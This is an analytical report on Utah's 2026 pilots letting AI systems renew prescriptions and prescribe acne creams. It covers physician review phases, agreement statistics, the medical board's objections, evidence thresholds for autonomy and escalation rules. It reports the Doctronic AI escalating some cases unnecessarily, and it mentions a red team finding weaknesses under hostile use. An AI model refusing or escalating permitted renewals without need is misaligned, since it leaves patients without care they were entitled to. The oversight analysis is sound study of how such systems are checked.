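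The agreement's 12-month term began when the parties signed it, more than two months before the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* made the pilot public on 6 January 2026. The term ended in late October that year. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year, but no published extension is known.

### One refill request

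Suppose the man in the blood-pressure example is about to run out of lisinopril, which is on Doctronic's list. Under the agreement, his request goes through these steps:

1. He opens a free account. Doctronic tells him that he is dealing with generative AI, how it will use his data and how to complain to the state, and he has to acknowledge this before going on.
2. An outside company verifies his identity. The system also checks that he is physically in Utah, according to TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026).
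3. He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the name, drug and dose from the picture, and turns him away with a technical support address if it can't match them to him.
4. The system looks him up in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
5. The AI interviews him. It asks what he takes and why, whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It also asks what has changed in his health and whether he has had the blood tests the drug calls for.
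6. The AI compares his answers with clinical guidelines. It then either renews the prescription and sends it to the pharmacy he has chosen, or escalates the case to a physician.
7. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The renewal costs the patient $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by a law firm.

The man's blood pressure is still too high on 10 mg, so another 90 days of the same tablets would be the wrong treatment. The AI isn't allowed to raise the dose, so the best it can do is notice the problem and escalate. Because it asks whether the drug is working, it has a fair chance of doing that if he knows his readings.

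The high potassium result is harder to find. Under the original agreement, the system looks up prescriptions but not laboratory results, so it would get the result only if the patient reported it. If it asked whether he has had his blood tests, he could truthfully answer yes without mentioning the result.

### Which drugs the AI may renew

The AI may only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It can't change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

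News reports usually put the number of drugs at about 190. The agreement lists 192, but the State of Utah later told its medical board that one drug had come off the list, which may be why Fierce Healthcare counts 191. Some entries are supplements, such as melatonin and vitamin E. Others carry serious risks, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the diabetes drug glipizide, which can lower blood sugar too far, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones in some patients.

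Doctronic left out all injected drugs, including insulin. Warfarin, lithium and digoxin, which require blood tests to keep the dose safe, are also missing from its list. The list does include ibuprofen, celecoxib and several similar painkillers, so TownLift's report that the pilot excludes pain drugs is too broad.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low-risk, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). That seems right for most people who take them. But refusing a renewal can also cause harm. A patient with an irregular heartbeat who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke, so refusing every doubtful request for it would not be safe.

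Doctronic justifies the pilot largely by pointing to this second risk. Matt Pavelle, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. He includes being unable to afford the drug in that friction, but a quicker renewal doesn't help with that. The agreement also cites Doctronic's study of urgent-care visits as evidence that the AI is accurate, but that study didn't test renewals.

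### Three phases

Physicians have a smaller role in the pilot as more patients use it. In phase one, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI issues renewals by itself and physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and examine escalated cases more closely every quarter.

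Published accounts of these numbers differ. Dinsmore writes that a physician must check the first 250 renewals of each drug class, and that reviewers then sample about 10%. Fierce Healthcare also reports that 10% of cases are reviewed in phase two. The signed agreement is clear that the 250 are patients and that phase two has no sampling. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but no published amendment is known, so the signed version is the best guide to what Doctronic must do.

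The list sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 renewals per class would mean 2,250 checked renewals before the AI acted alone. The agreement requires only 250 patients, spread over 192 entries. If each patient renewed one drug, that would be little more than one patient per entry, and common drugs such as lisinopril will make up much of the total. The AI could therefore start renewing many of the less common drugs on its own before a physician has checked any of its renewals of them.

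The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required level for any measure. As written, the pilot moves to phase two once 250 patients have used it, regardless of how well the AI performed, unless the office uses its power to stop the move.

Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one in its seventh month. Either fewer than 250 patients had completed a request by then, or the office had continued prior review for longer than the agreement requires. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so there may be many more renewals than patients.

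### The first results

In May, the state published a datasheet on the pilot's first five months. The Fierce Healthcare article and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report its contents, but they give percentages without the number of requests they are based on. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and if the office followed the agreement's count, it included at most 250 patients.

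The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests. The first physician to look at a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a confirming laboratory result, and the case went to a second physician. At least one of the two endorsed the renewal in 97% of cases. Converted into counts, and rounded, the results look like this:

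| What happened | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| First physician agreed | 66 |
| First physician wanted more information, second physician agreed with the AI | 4 |
| Neither physician endorsed the renewal | 2 |
| **AI escalated the case** | **28** |
| Physician agreed that it needed escalating | 19 |
| Physician thought the AI overly cautious | 9 |

The first physician thus agreed with the AI on about 85 of every 100 requests. The AI escalated about nine unnecessarily and may have failed to escalate between two and six that needed it, depending on which physician is right. Unnecessary escalations are the better kind of error for a system that is about to work alone.

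The second review could only raise the agreement rate, which went from 91% to 97%, because only disputed cases went to a second physician. If a second physician had also reviewed the 66 renewals the first approved, some would probably have drawn objections. Even among the disputed cases, the second physician upheld about one objection in three. When two doctors read the same interview and one still wants a blood test, it isn't obvious that the other should have the final say.

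Both physicians also judged whether the renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. Like the reviewers in Google's studies, they could correct the AI's reasoning but couldn't catch a wrong answer from the patient or a result that nobody mentioned. The renewal for the man with high potassium could pass both reviews and count as a success for the AI.

In the datasheet, the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. More approvals would please patients, and the company charges for renewals, but each adjustment risks making the system miss some cases it would have rightly escalated. The AI that starts to act alone may also differ slightly from the one the physicians checked, because the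 agreement does not require the count of 250 to restart after the system is changed.

The amount of work the AI will save is easier to estimate. Physicians save no time in phase two because they still review every request, only later. In phase three, they would handle the 28 escalated cases in every 100 and review a sample of four to seven of the others, so they would see about a third of all requests. After three months, however, the office had no robust evidence that patients benefited, and it had scheduled most measurements of patient benefit for the later phases.

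### Who checked the AI

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. They had no obvious reason to let dangerous renewals through, since their licences and their employer's reputation were at risk. But the company needed a high agreement rate for the pilot to continue, and every reviewer knew the AI's answer.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic also rated none of the disagreements between its AI and its physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". A physician had approved every renewal, so this record reflects the AI and the physicians together. It would have looked the same if the physicians had stopped several dangerous renewals.

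An outside red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, found potential weaknesses under hostile use. However, the office judged that the pilot's safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

In slides for the medical board, Boyd claims that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. If so, the AI's judgment on renewals is hard to distinguish from that of a doctor working from the same interview. The published percentages can't confirm this, because nobody has reported how two physicians' decisions compared on the undisputed cases.

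The same slides announced an independent evaluation that would include checking the data Doctronic had reported. No results are known. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state presented several new pilots and outside evaluators on 5 October. Such an evaluator would be most useful if it gave a sample of cases to physicians who don't work for the company, showing them the patient's full record but not the AI's recommendation.

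### A stricter test for psychiatric drugs

Legion Health is a psychiatric clinic that uses AI alongside its clinicians. Its agreement with the state covers renewals of maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, stable patients answer a few questions about how they are doing, and the AI either sends the refill to the pharmacy or connects them to a clinician. The AI may not renew controlled drugs, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts trigger an escalation.

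Legion's phases resemble Doctronic's, but they are measured in requests instead of patients and have pass marks. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out. They must then agree on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion fails if physicians disagree with its AI on five or more of the first 250 requests, or on ten or more of the next 1,000.

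Doctronic's AI would have failed the first of these tests on either its 91% or its 97% figure. The comparison is a little unfair, since Legion's patients are stable and take a small group of similar drugs, and Legion may calculate its agreement rate differently. Still, Utah let Doctronic's system, which has a much longer drug list, go ahead without any pass mark.

A pass mark of 98% agreement with reviewers also has problems. Physicians in the Doctronic pilot disagreed with one another about most of the disputed renewals, and no improvement in the AI would make it agree with both sides. Legion's AI can reach the mark by escalating every doubtful case, which protects patients but saves less work. It could also reach the mark if reviewers became more willing to approve its decisions, even if the decisions were no better. No results from Legion's pilot are known yet.

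The case for taking some risk is stronger in psychiatry than in most of medicine. Up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care, according to the office's fact sheet. Someone who abruptly stops an antidepressant because no one was free to renew it can become quite ill.

### First prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's AI chooses a treatment itself, whereas Doctronic and Legion continue one that a clinician chose. Adults in Utah send pictures of their face through the company's app and answer questions, and the AI selects a treatment from pre-approved pathways. It can offer only products that go on the skin, and it doesn't take severe cases. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

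The pilot runs until 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The table compares its stages with those of the two renewal pilots.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills of acne treatments for the skin |
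| Physician approves each prescription first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physicians review after the fact | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients, with reviews every day |
| After that | 5–10% each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

Nolla's AI covers more of the seven steps of patient care than Doctronic's, because it takes a history, decides whether the problem is acne, and chooses the drug and how to use it. It also needs the fewest patients before it may act alone. This is defensible because the stakes are low and daily reviews let a physician correct most mistakes after one or two applications of the cream.

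The main danger is that a rash or spot isn't acne at all. Physicians reviewing Nolla's cases can presumably see the same photographs as the AI, which gives them an independent check that Doctronic's reviewers lack. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. ASCO AI in Oncology doesn't give the number of cases or mention whether the clinicians saw the AI's choice first, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

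Utah seems to have learned from its first prescribing contract, with Doctronic, before it wrote Nolla's. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's 12 months start when the service opens rather than when the parties sign. Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output, a restriction missing from Doctronic's contract, and the office reviews the terms before launch. The agreement also provides for sharing data with outside auditors whom the office has vetted. It is fairly permissive about advertising. Nolla may advertise products to people while they use the AI if it labels the advertisements and discloses who is paying, but some users will have trouble telling a labelled advertisement for a skin product from medical advice.

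Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions of federal law. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it therefore needed FDA authorization before the pilot began, and whether federal law allows software to prescribe at all. Nolla's agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

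Two more pilots had been approved but had not begun by early October. August AI, a health companion app, will authorize routine refills. Expect Fitness will design exercise and care plans for women with pelvic floor problems, extending the state's experiment from drugs to physical therapy. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three October pilots could eventually run without human review. The office has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organizations to test AI tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). By the time of Boyd's slides, the office had about 40 more proposals to consider.

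### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. The board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

The board's complaint was partly about procedure. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI* quotes the board as insisting that people with medical backgrounds must review such proposals before they start, and suggesting that financial motives had overridden patient safety. The board's annoyance is easy to understand, because in its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic describes the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn and promises to share the results with it.

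The board argued on medical grounds that a renewal is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check that the dose is still right, that the drug still works, and that no side effect or new interaction has appeared. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, made the same point in a letter to the board's chair. It added that a refill request may be the moment when a doctor discovers that the patient is getting worse. The college objects to any AI that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time and taking responsibility for them.

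The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied the next day and declined to suspend the pilot. It argued that each agreement is a controlled test and that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in phase one. That is a good answer to the demand for *immediate* suspension, since the AI could not yet harm anyone unless a physician made the same mistake, but it doesn't address the objection to phase two, when the review comes after the patient has the drug. Hooper Lundy also quotes the state's conclusion that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care". The office's status page from about the same time fits the evidence better. It said that the office had received two monthly reports and that it was too early for firm conclusions about performance.

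Doctronic responds to the medical argument by saying that doctors often renew prescriptions without talking to the patient. This clearly has some merit, because a busy physician who approves forty refills between appointments doesn't ask each patient about side effects, and Doctronic's AI does. The company is comparing its AI with ordinary practice, while the board and the college compare it with careful practice. Choosing between them would require measuring how many bad renewals ordinary practice lets through, and the pilot has no comparison group that could show this.

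Relations between the office and the board have improved since April. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that they had set up a joint working group, and the office has asked the board to help judge the current pilots and the new proposals. The office has also formed an advisory group of clinicians, researchers and policy experts. One member is Mello, who had warned in a commentary on the pilot about *scope creep*, the tendency of a tool to gain new uses with less scrutiny than it first received. Pavelle described the company's first drug list as very conservative and hopes to expand it to include injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe.

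### Access to the patient's record

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should be allowed to renew prescriptions only if it can see the patient's existing record from a clinician who treats them in person. The memorandum starts with the advantages of having the record, then weighs them against the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription, a comparison with ordinary practice that the company had also made. A doctor who covers for a colleague, or sees someone by video for the first time, often has no record either.

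The comparison is fair to Doctronic, but a doctor without the record can phone the clinic, or give a week's supply and ask the patient to come in. The AI may only issue a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case on. Requiring the record would also exclude people who have no regular clinic, who may need the service most. A compromise would be to require the record only for drugs whose safety depends on recent blood tests, such as lisinopril or apixaban, and let the AI renew an allergy tablet without it.

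Boyd's slides list better access to health records and continuity of care among the improvements to the pilot, so the state has moved at least partway towards its critics' position. How far it has moved depends on what the AI is required to do. Requiring it to connect to the health record, for example, would not protect the man on lisinopril unless it also had to read the scanned letters there.

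## Why high-stakes decisions need more evidence

Utah's companies began with prescription refills and skin creams. A hundred checked cases may be enough for an AI that prescribes acne cream, but they would be far too few for one that decides which people with chest pain can stay at home, even if it scored just as well. Its errors would do more harm, and the worst of them would probably be too rare to appear in a small sample.

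### One error rate, two amounts of harm

*Expected harm*, the average harm per decision, is the probability of an error multiplied by the average severity of an error. Suppose two AIs are each wrong in 1% of cases. One chooses acne creams, and a typical error gives the patient sore skin, which counts as the loss of one healthy day. The other decides whether people with chest pain can stay at home. If one in ten of its errors kills somebody who would have lived another ten years, the average loss per error is one year of life.

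| | Acne creams | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors | 100 | 100 |
| Average harm of an error | 1 day | 365 days |
| Total harm | 100 days | 36,500 days |
| Expected harm per decision | 14 minutes | 3.65 days |

An acne AI and a chest-pain AI both score 99%. To do as little harm per decision as the acne AI, the chest-pain AI could make only one error in 36,500 decisions.

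An average score also doesn't show which patients the errors affect. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, warn that a system with acceptable average quality can be dangerous if its worst errors occur in high-risk cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people with chest pain are having a heart attack. An AI that is wrong about ten people scores 99% whether it sends ten people with heartburn to hospital or tells ten people having heart attacks to stay at home. In the second case, it misses a fifth of the heart attacks.

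### What a clean record can show

In most pilots nothing terrible happens, and the people in charge have to work out how much that is worth. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on *p* is the rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This formula, the *rule of three* applied earlier to NOHARM, gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for series of more than 30 patients, at a time when surgeons were reporting keyhole operations without a single death.

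| Cases without serious harm | Upper bound on the rate | Serious harms this would allow in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first two rows are the points at which Utah's renewal pilots relax their reviews. Showing that serious harm happens less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without serious harm. If one serious harm occurs, it takes about 47,000 cases in total.

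The true rate for another month of lisinopril is presumably far below 1.2%. Doctors believe this because they have prescribed the drug for decades, and the 250 cases add little to that belief. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, recommends including such knowledge openly in the calculation. An AI that starts new heart drugs has no comparable history, so much more of the evidence has to come from its clean record.

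The rule also depends on assumptions that can easily fail in a pilot. The cases have to be independent, but a patient who renews three drugs in one evening gives the AI one set of answers, which may be wrong for all three. Somebody also has to detect every serious harm. If half go undetected, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. A 12-month pilot could also miss harms that are slow to appear. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warned in its letter that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

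The bound also applies only if the model and the kinds of patients stay the same. A bound from 250 mostly ordinary renewals is weak evidence about the unusual ones. If only five of those patients took the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, five cases without serious harm are compatible with a serious-harm rate as high as 45% for that drug.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many test cases are needed from how bad each possible mistake would be. The paper is about testing general AI models for harmful output, but the arithmetic also applies to medicine. Suppose an evaluator must decide whether a system does harm at a certain rate or half that rate, and considers both equally likely at first. If releasing the worse system would be 100 times as bad as holding back the better one, the evaluator needs 915 cases without harm when the higher rate is 1%,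 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

### Agreement with physicians

Utah's pilots mostly track how often physicians agree with the AI, because disagreements are common enough to measure. Legion's AI can pass its first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests. That is an agreement rate of 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 96% to 99.4%. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass this test about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail it about one time in nine.

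*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. Under its framework, from the data company Scale AI, an agent qualifies only if the lower end of the interval is above the target. With a 98% target and 250 cases, this would allow one disagreement instead of four.

Physicians' agreement with the AI doesn't measure safety, however strict the calculation. Physicians can endorse a dangerous renewal, as with the scanned potassium result, or object to a harmless one because they would have given a 30-day supply instead of 90. A pilot has to follow up with patients to tell dangerous renewals from harmless ones.

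Physicians also disagree with one another, as they did in the Doctronic pilot. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same company's benchmark of 750 questions about real hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. When two clinicians judged the same 25 cases from the same reports, they agreed on 80% of them, though those cases were harder than most refill decisions.

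Reviewers who see only the AI's conclusion may also approve one that is correct but badly reasoned. A shortcut that works for one patient can fail for the next. The benchmark's clinicians listed prohibited shortcuts, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. When only correct answers reached without a shortcut counted, the 16 systems scored 5 to 15 points lower, though the exact figures are uncertain because an AI judge identified the shortcuts.

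### Asking the same question again

A language model can give different answers to the same question, but most tests run each question only once. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on 148 of their cases, which they selected to include extra ones that can't be settled from the record.

| System | Average accuracy | Right all three times | Same wrong answer all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
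| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 20.9% |

When asked the same question repeatedly, Opus 4.8 changed its verdict at least once on about a fifth of the cases. A patient whose treatment depended on one of those verdicts would be relying partly on luck. Repeating the question exposes this kind of error, but not the errors in the last column, where the system gives the same wrong verdict every time.

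Rewording a question may not expose a wrong answer. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a small model, Gemma 2, 200 exam questions, each worded in five styles. On 77 of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer all five times. A system that acts alone needs to be consistent, but consistency is weak evidence that its answers are right.

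Testing an agent that places orders requires comparing its orders across repeated runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, the mock record system, five times each with identical inputs. With moderate randomness allowed, a small Llama model placed an order in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between runs. It sometimes placed no order in 26 tasks, and it changed the order's contents in 28, including the drug in five and the dose in three. The benchmark failed 22 of the 43 tasks on every run, so its scores hid the differences in those tasks.

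These were small, compressed models that failed most of the tasks, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't expect their rates to apply elsewhere. They found no task in which a model passed every time and still changed what it ordered. Their results are a good reason to test leading models the same way, but they are weak evidence of how those models would do. Switching off the randomness only partly fixes the problem. The models then repeated themselves exactly on a private machine, but not always on one handling other requests at the same time, as a hospital's server would.

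Better design can make a system's answers more consistent. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system that follows a written guideline to judge how urgently patients need care. It was run ten times on each of 50 cases and gave the right answer every time on 47 of them. A comparison system that searched the web changed its answer on 13 of the 50.

Repeating cases doesn't enlarge the sample for the rule of three. Running 250 cases four times shows more reliably how the AI handles those 250 patients, but it doesn't provide evidence about 1,000 patients.

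### When the model changes

All of this evidence describes one version of a system. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, researchers queried commercial models in February 2026 and decided against repeating the test months later, because a different answer could have come from an unannounced update instead of ordinary variation.

A newer model isn't always better at a particular task. On all 750 cases in *CliniCARE-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.2% and the older GPT-5.5 scored 76.1%, though a difference that small could be mostly chance. The newer model's stated confidence was also a much poorer guide to whether it was right, which matters more than the score difference if a clinic uses that confidence to decide which cases a physician sees.

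Evidence from the old version is still useful after an update, since two versions usually share most of their strengths. A developer can also test the new version on stored cases, as the makers of IDx-DR did. But stored cases cover only situations that somebody has already recorded, and 30,000 cases without a fault in the old version can't rule out a rare fault that the update introduced.

### Permission that can grow and shrink

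Several groups therefore propose granting authority for one task, one model version and one setting at a time. For example, a clinic might let one version of a model renew lisinopril at the same dose for adults with a normal potassium result in the past six months. The permission would lapse when the developer replaced that version. If a patient were seriously harmed, physicians would go back to approving every renewal.

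Zabolotnii and colleagues describe three levels that an AI moves through as evidence accumulates. It first only watches for problems and raises alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes limited actions in clearly defined situations.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a design from Duke University, adds a way to enforce such limits. It puts a separate rule-based program between the agent and the hospital's systems. This program checks each proposed action against the patient's data and the hospital's policies, then approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or sends it to a person. High-risk orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them. The agent gains autonomy separately for each type of task, and a "circuit breaker" automatically reduces it if results get worse. A new version has to pass tests on earlier cases and run silently before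 it goes live.

*READY or Not* describes a statistical method for choosing and testing how an AI's work is reviewed. An organization sets a target for how often the AI and its reviewers together must get a case right. It uses one set of cases to find the cheapest review arrangement that meets the target, then fixes that arrangement and tests it on new cases. Any later change requires a test on another set of new cases. The organization can also set a separate limit on severe errors. This matters for high-stakes work because the overall target counts a trivial mistake the same as a fatal one.

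Nobody has yet shown in live care that these frameworks make patients safer. Zabolotnii and colleagues present a design but no trial. The Duke team demonstrated parts of its framework on past hospital records, using transfers to nursing facilities as the example, and has proposed a pilot. Scale AI's team tested its method on 16 systems using the benchmark's stored cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but people would have had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's to reach the 76% target. This is good evidence that accuracy alone can't determine how much freedom a system should have. However, that target is low, and the calculation used an assumed level of performance for the human reviewers.

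Withdrawing authority takes much less evidence than granting it. Suppose the limit is one serious harm in 10,000 cases. A system at that limit would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of causing two or more serious harms in its first 1,000 cases, so two early harms are a strong reason to withdraw its authority. Kaur likewise finds that when harm is rare, one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean record. A clinic can act on such evidence only if it hears about the harms and its physicians have time to take the cases back.

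### The cost of waiting

Requiring 30,000 clean cases can itself lead to deaths. If an AI is safer than the care patients get now, delaying it leaves them with the more dangerous option. Doctors make mistakes too, and some patients can't get a doctor at all. At Penda's clinics, reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI. In the NOHARM study, giving no advice was potentially more dangerous than following the worst model. Doctronic makes a similar argument for its pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, co-founder Adam Oskowitz said missed medicines lead to more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs.

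The harm the AI causes should then be compared with the harm under current care, including harm to people who don't receive that care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took this approach in its May memorandum, which also considers how the risks differ between emergency, urgent and chronic care.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the comparison can change. Each year 10,000 people need a renewal. Under ordinary care, 1,000 of them don't get one in time, and 1% of those suffer serious harm. Physicians' renewals seriously harm 0.2% of the other 9,000. With the AI, only 200 people don't get a renewal in time. The table assumes that the AI's renewals cause harm at the highest rate consistent with its clean record.

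| | Serious harms from renewals | Serious harms from going without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| AI after 250 clean cases | 118 | 2 | 120 |
| AI after 1,250 clean cases | 24 | 2 | 26 |

The AI does as well as ordinary care if its renewals seriously harm no more than 0.27% of patients, and about 1,130 clean cases are enough to show that. If its true rate is one in 10,000, it would cause or fail to prevent only about three serious harms a year. Waiting for the remaining 29,000 cases would then lead to about 25 more serious harms for each year of delay. But if the true rate is 1.2%, releasing the AI after 250 cases would add about 92 serious harms a year.

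The number of cases an AI needs depends heavily on how safe ordinary care is, which few clinics have measured. If physicians' renewals harmed only 0.02% of patients and every patient got theirs on time, the AI would need 15,000 cases without harm to show that it was no worse.

Using the upper bound also puts any new system at a disadvantage. A doctor with 25,000 clean renewals has a bound of 0.012%, so an AI with 250 looks 100 times as dangerous, although neither has hurt anyone. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare treatments can produce incoherent results for reasons like this. An analyst could instead use an average estimate, which would be about 0.4% after 250 clean cases if every rate of harm seemed equally likely beforehand. The AI's total would then fall from 120 to 41, which is still worse than ordinary care.

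The harm from delay therefore lowers the amount of evidence needed, but not in proportion. In Kaur's formula, making delay ten times as harmful only reduces the number of cases needed from 92,097 to about 46,000. Delay also does less harm when patients can use the AI while the evidence accumulates. In the first phase of Utah's pilots, patients get their renewals as soon as a physician approves them, so delay mainly harms those for whom no physician has time.

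Patients who can't easily reach a doctor have the strongest claim to an AI that acts alone. Someone with chest pain two streets from an emergency department already has a very good option, and an AI would have to be almost flawless to justify replacing it. An AI that falls short of that standard might still save lives in a village six hours from the nearest doctor.

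## How cases are escalated to a physician

Even an AI that only renews prescriptions sees some patients it shouldn't treat alone, and so would one working far from the nearest doctor. The safety of either depends heavily on whether it identifies those patients and whether a physician then responds.

### What triggers an escalation

Designers can give an AI five kinds of reason to hand over a case. A fixed exclusion bars the AI from certain drugs, patients or decisions. A danger sign requires a clinician, even if the request looks routine. The AI may also find conflicting information or be unsure what to do. Finally, the patient or a pharmacist can ask for a human.

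Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy includes all five. The office's fact sheet on the Legion agreement lists three, though the contract may contain more.

| Trigger | Doctronic (common drugs) | Legion (psychiatric drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exclusion | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances, any drug not on the list | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics |
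| Danger sign | Possible complications from the drug, dangerous interactions, signs that the patient is getting worse | Suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy, severe side effects |
| Conflicting information | A newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, or any other contradiction the AI detects | None listed |
| Uncertainty | A case more complex than a preset threshold | None listed |
| Request | The patient at any point, or the pharmacist | The patient |

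Fixed exclusions are the most dependable, because a simple program can compare a drug's name with a list. Danger signs are harder to catch, because the AI has to detect them in what the patient writes. For example, antidepressants can set off mania in some people. A patient in a manic episode may report that he has never felt better, and Legion's AI would have to recognize that as a warning sign.

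Doctronic's contract doesn't name pregnancy as a trigger for escalation, although lisinopril, which is on its list, can harm a fetus. The AI may well ask about pregnancy anyway, but the contract doesn't require it to. The contract also doesn't define the complexity threshold, so an outsider can't check whether the AI applies it correctly.

When patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, they can catch problems that the software has missed. For example, a pharmacist may know that a customer has just started a drug from another clinic. In its second phase, Doctronic must measure how often people make these requests. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the AI makes few mistakes or that few people notice them.

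### When the AI should act alone

A simple rule covers the choice between acting and escalating. If *p* is the probability that the AI's decision is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong decision does, and *C* the cost of having a physician review it, the AI should act alone only when

*p* × *H* < *C*.

*C* includes both the physician's time and the harm the patient suffers by waiting. The AI may act only if the probability of error is no higher than *C* ÷ *H*.

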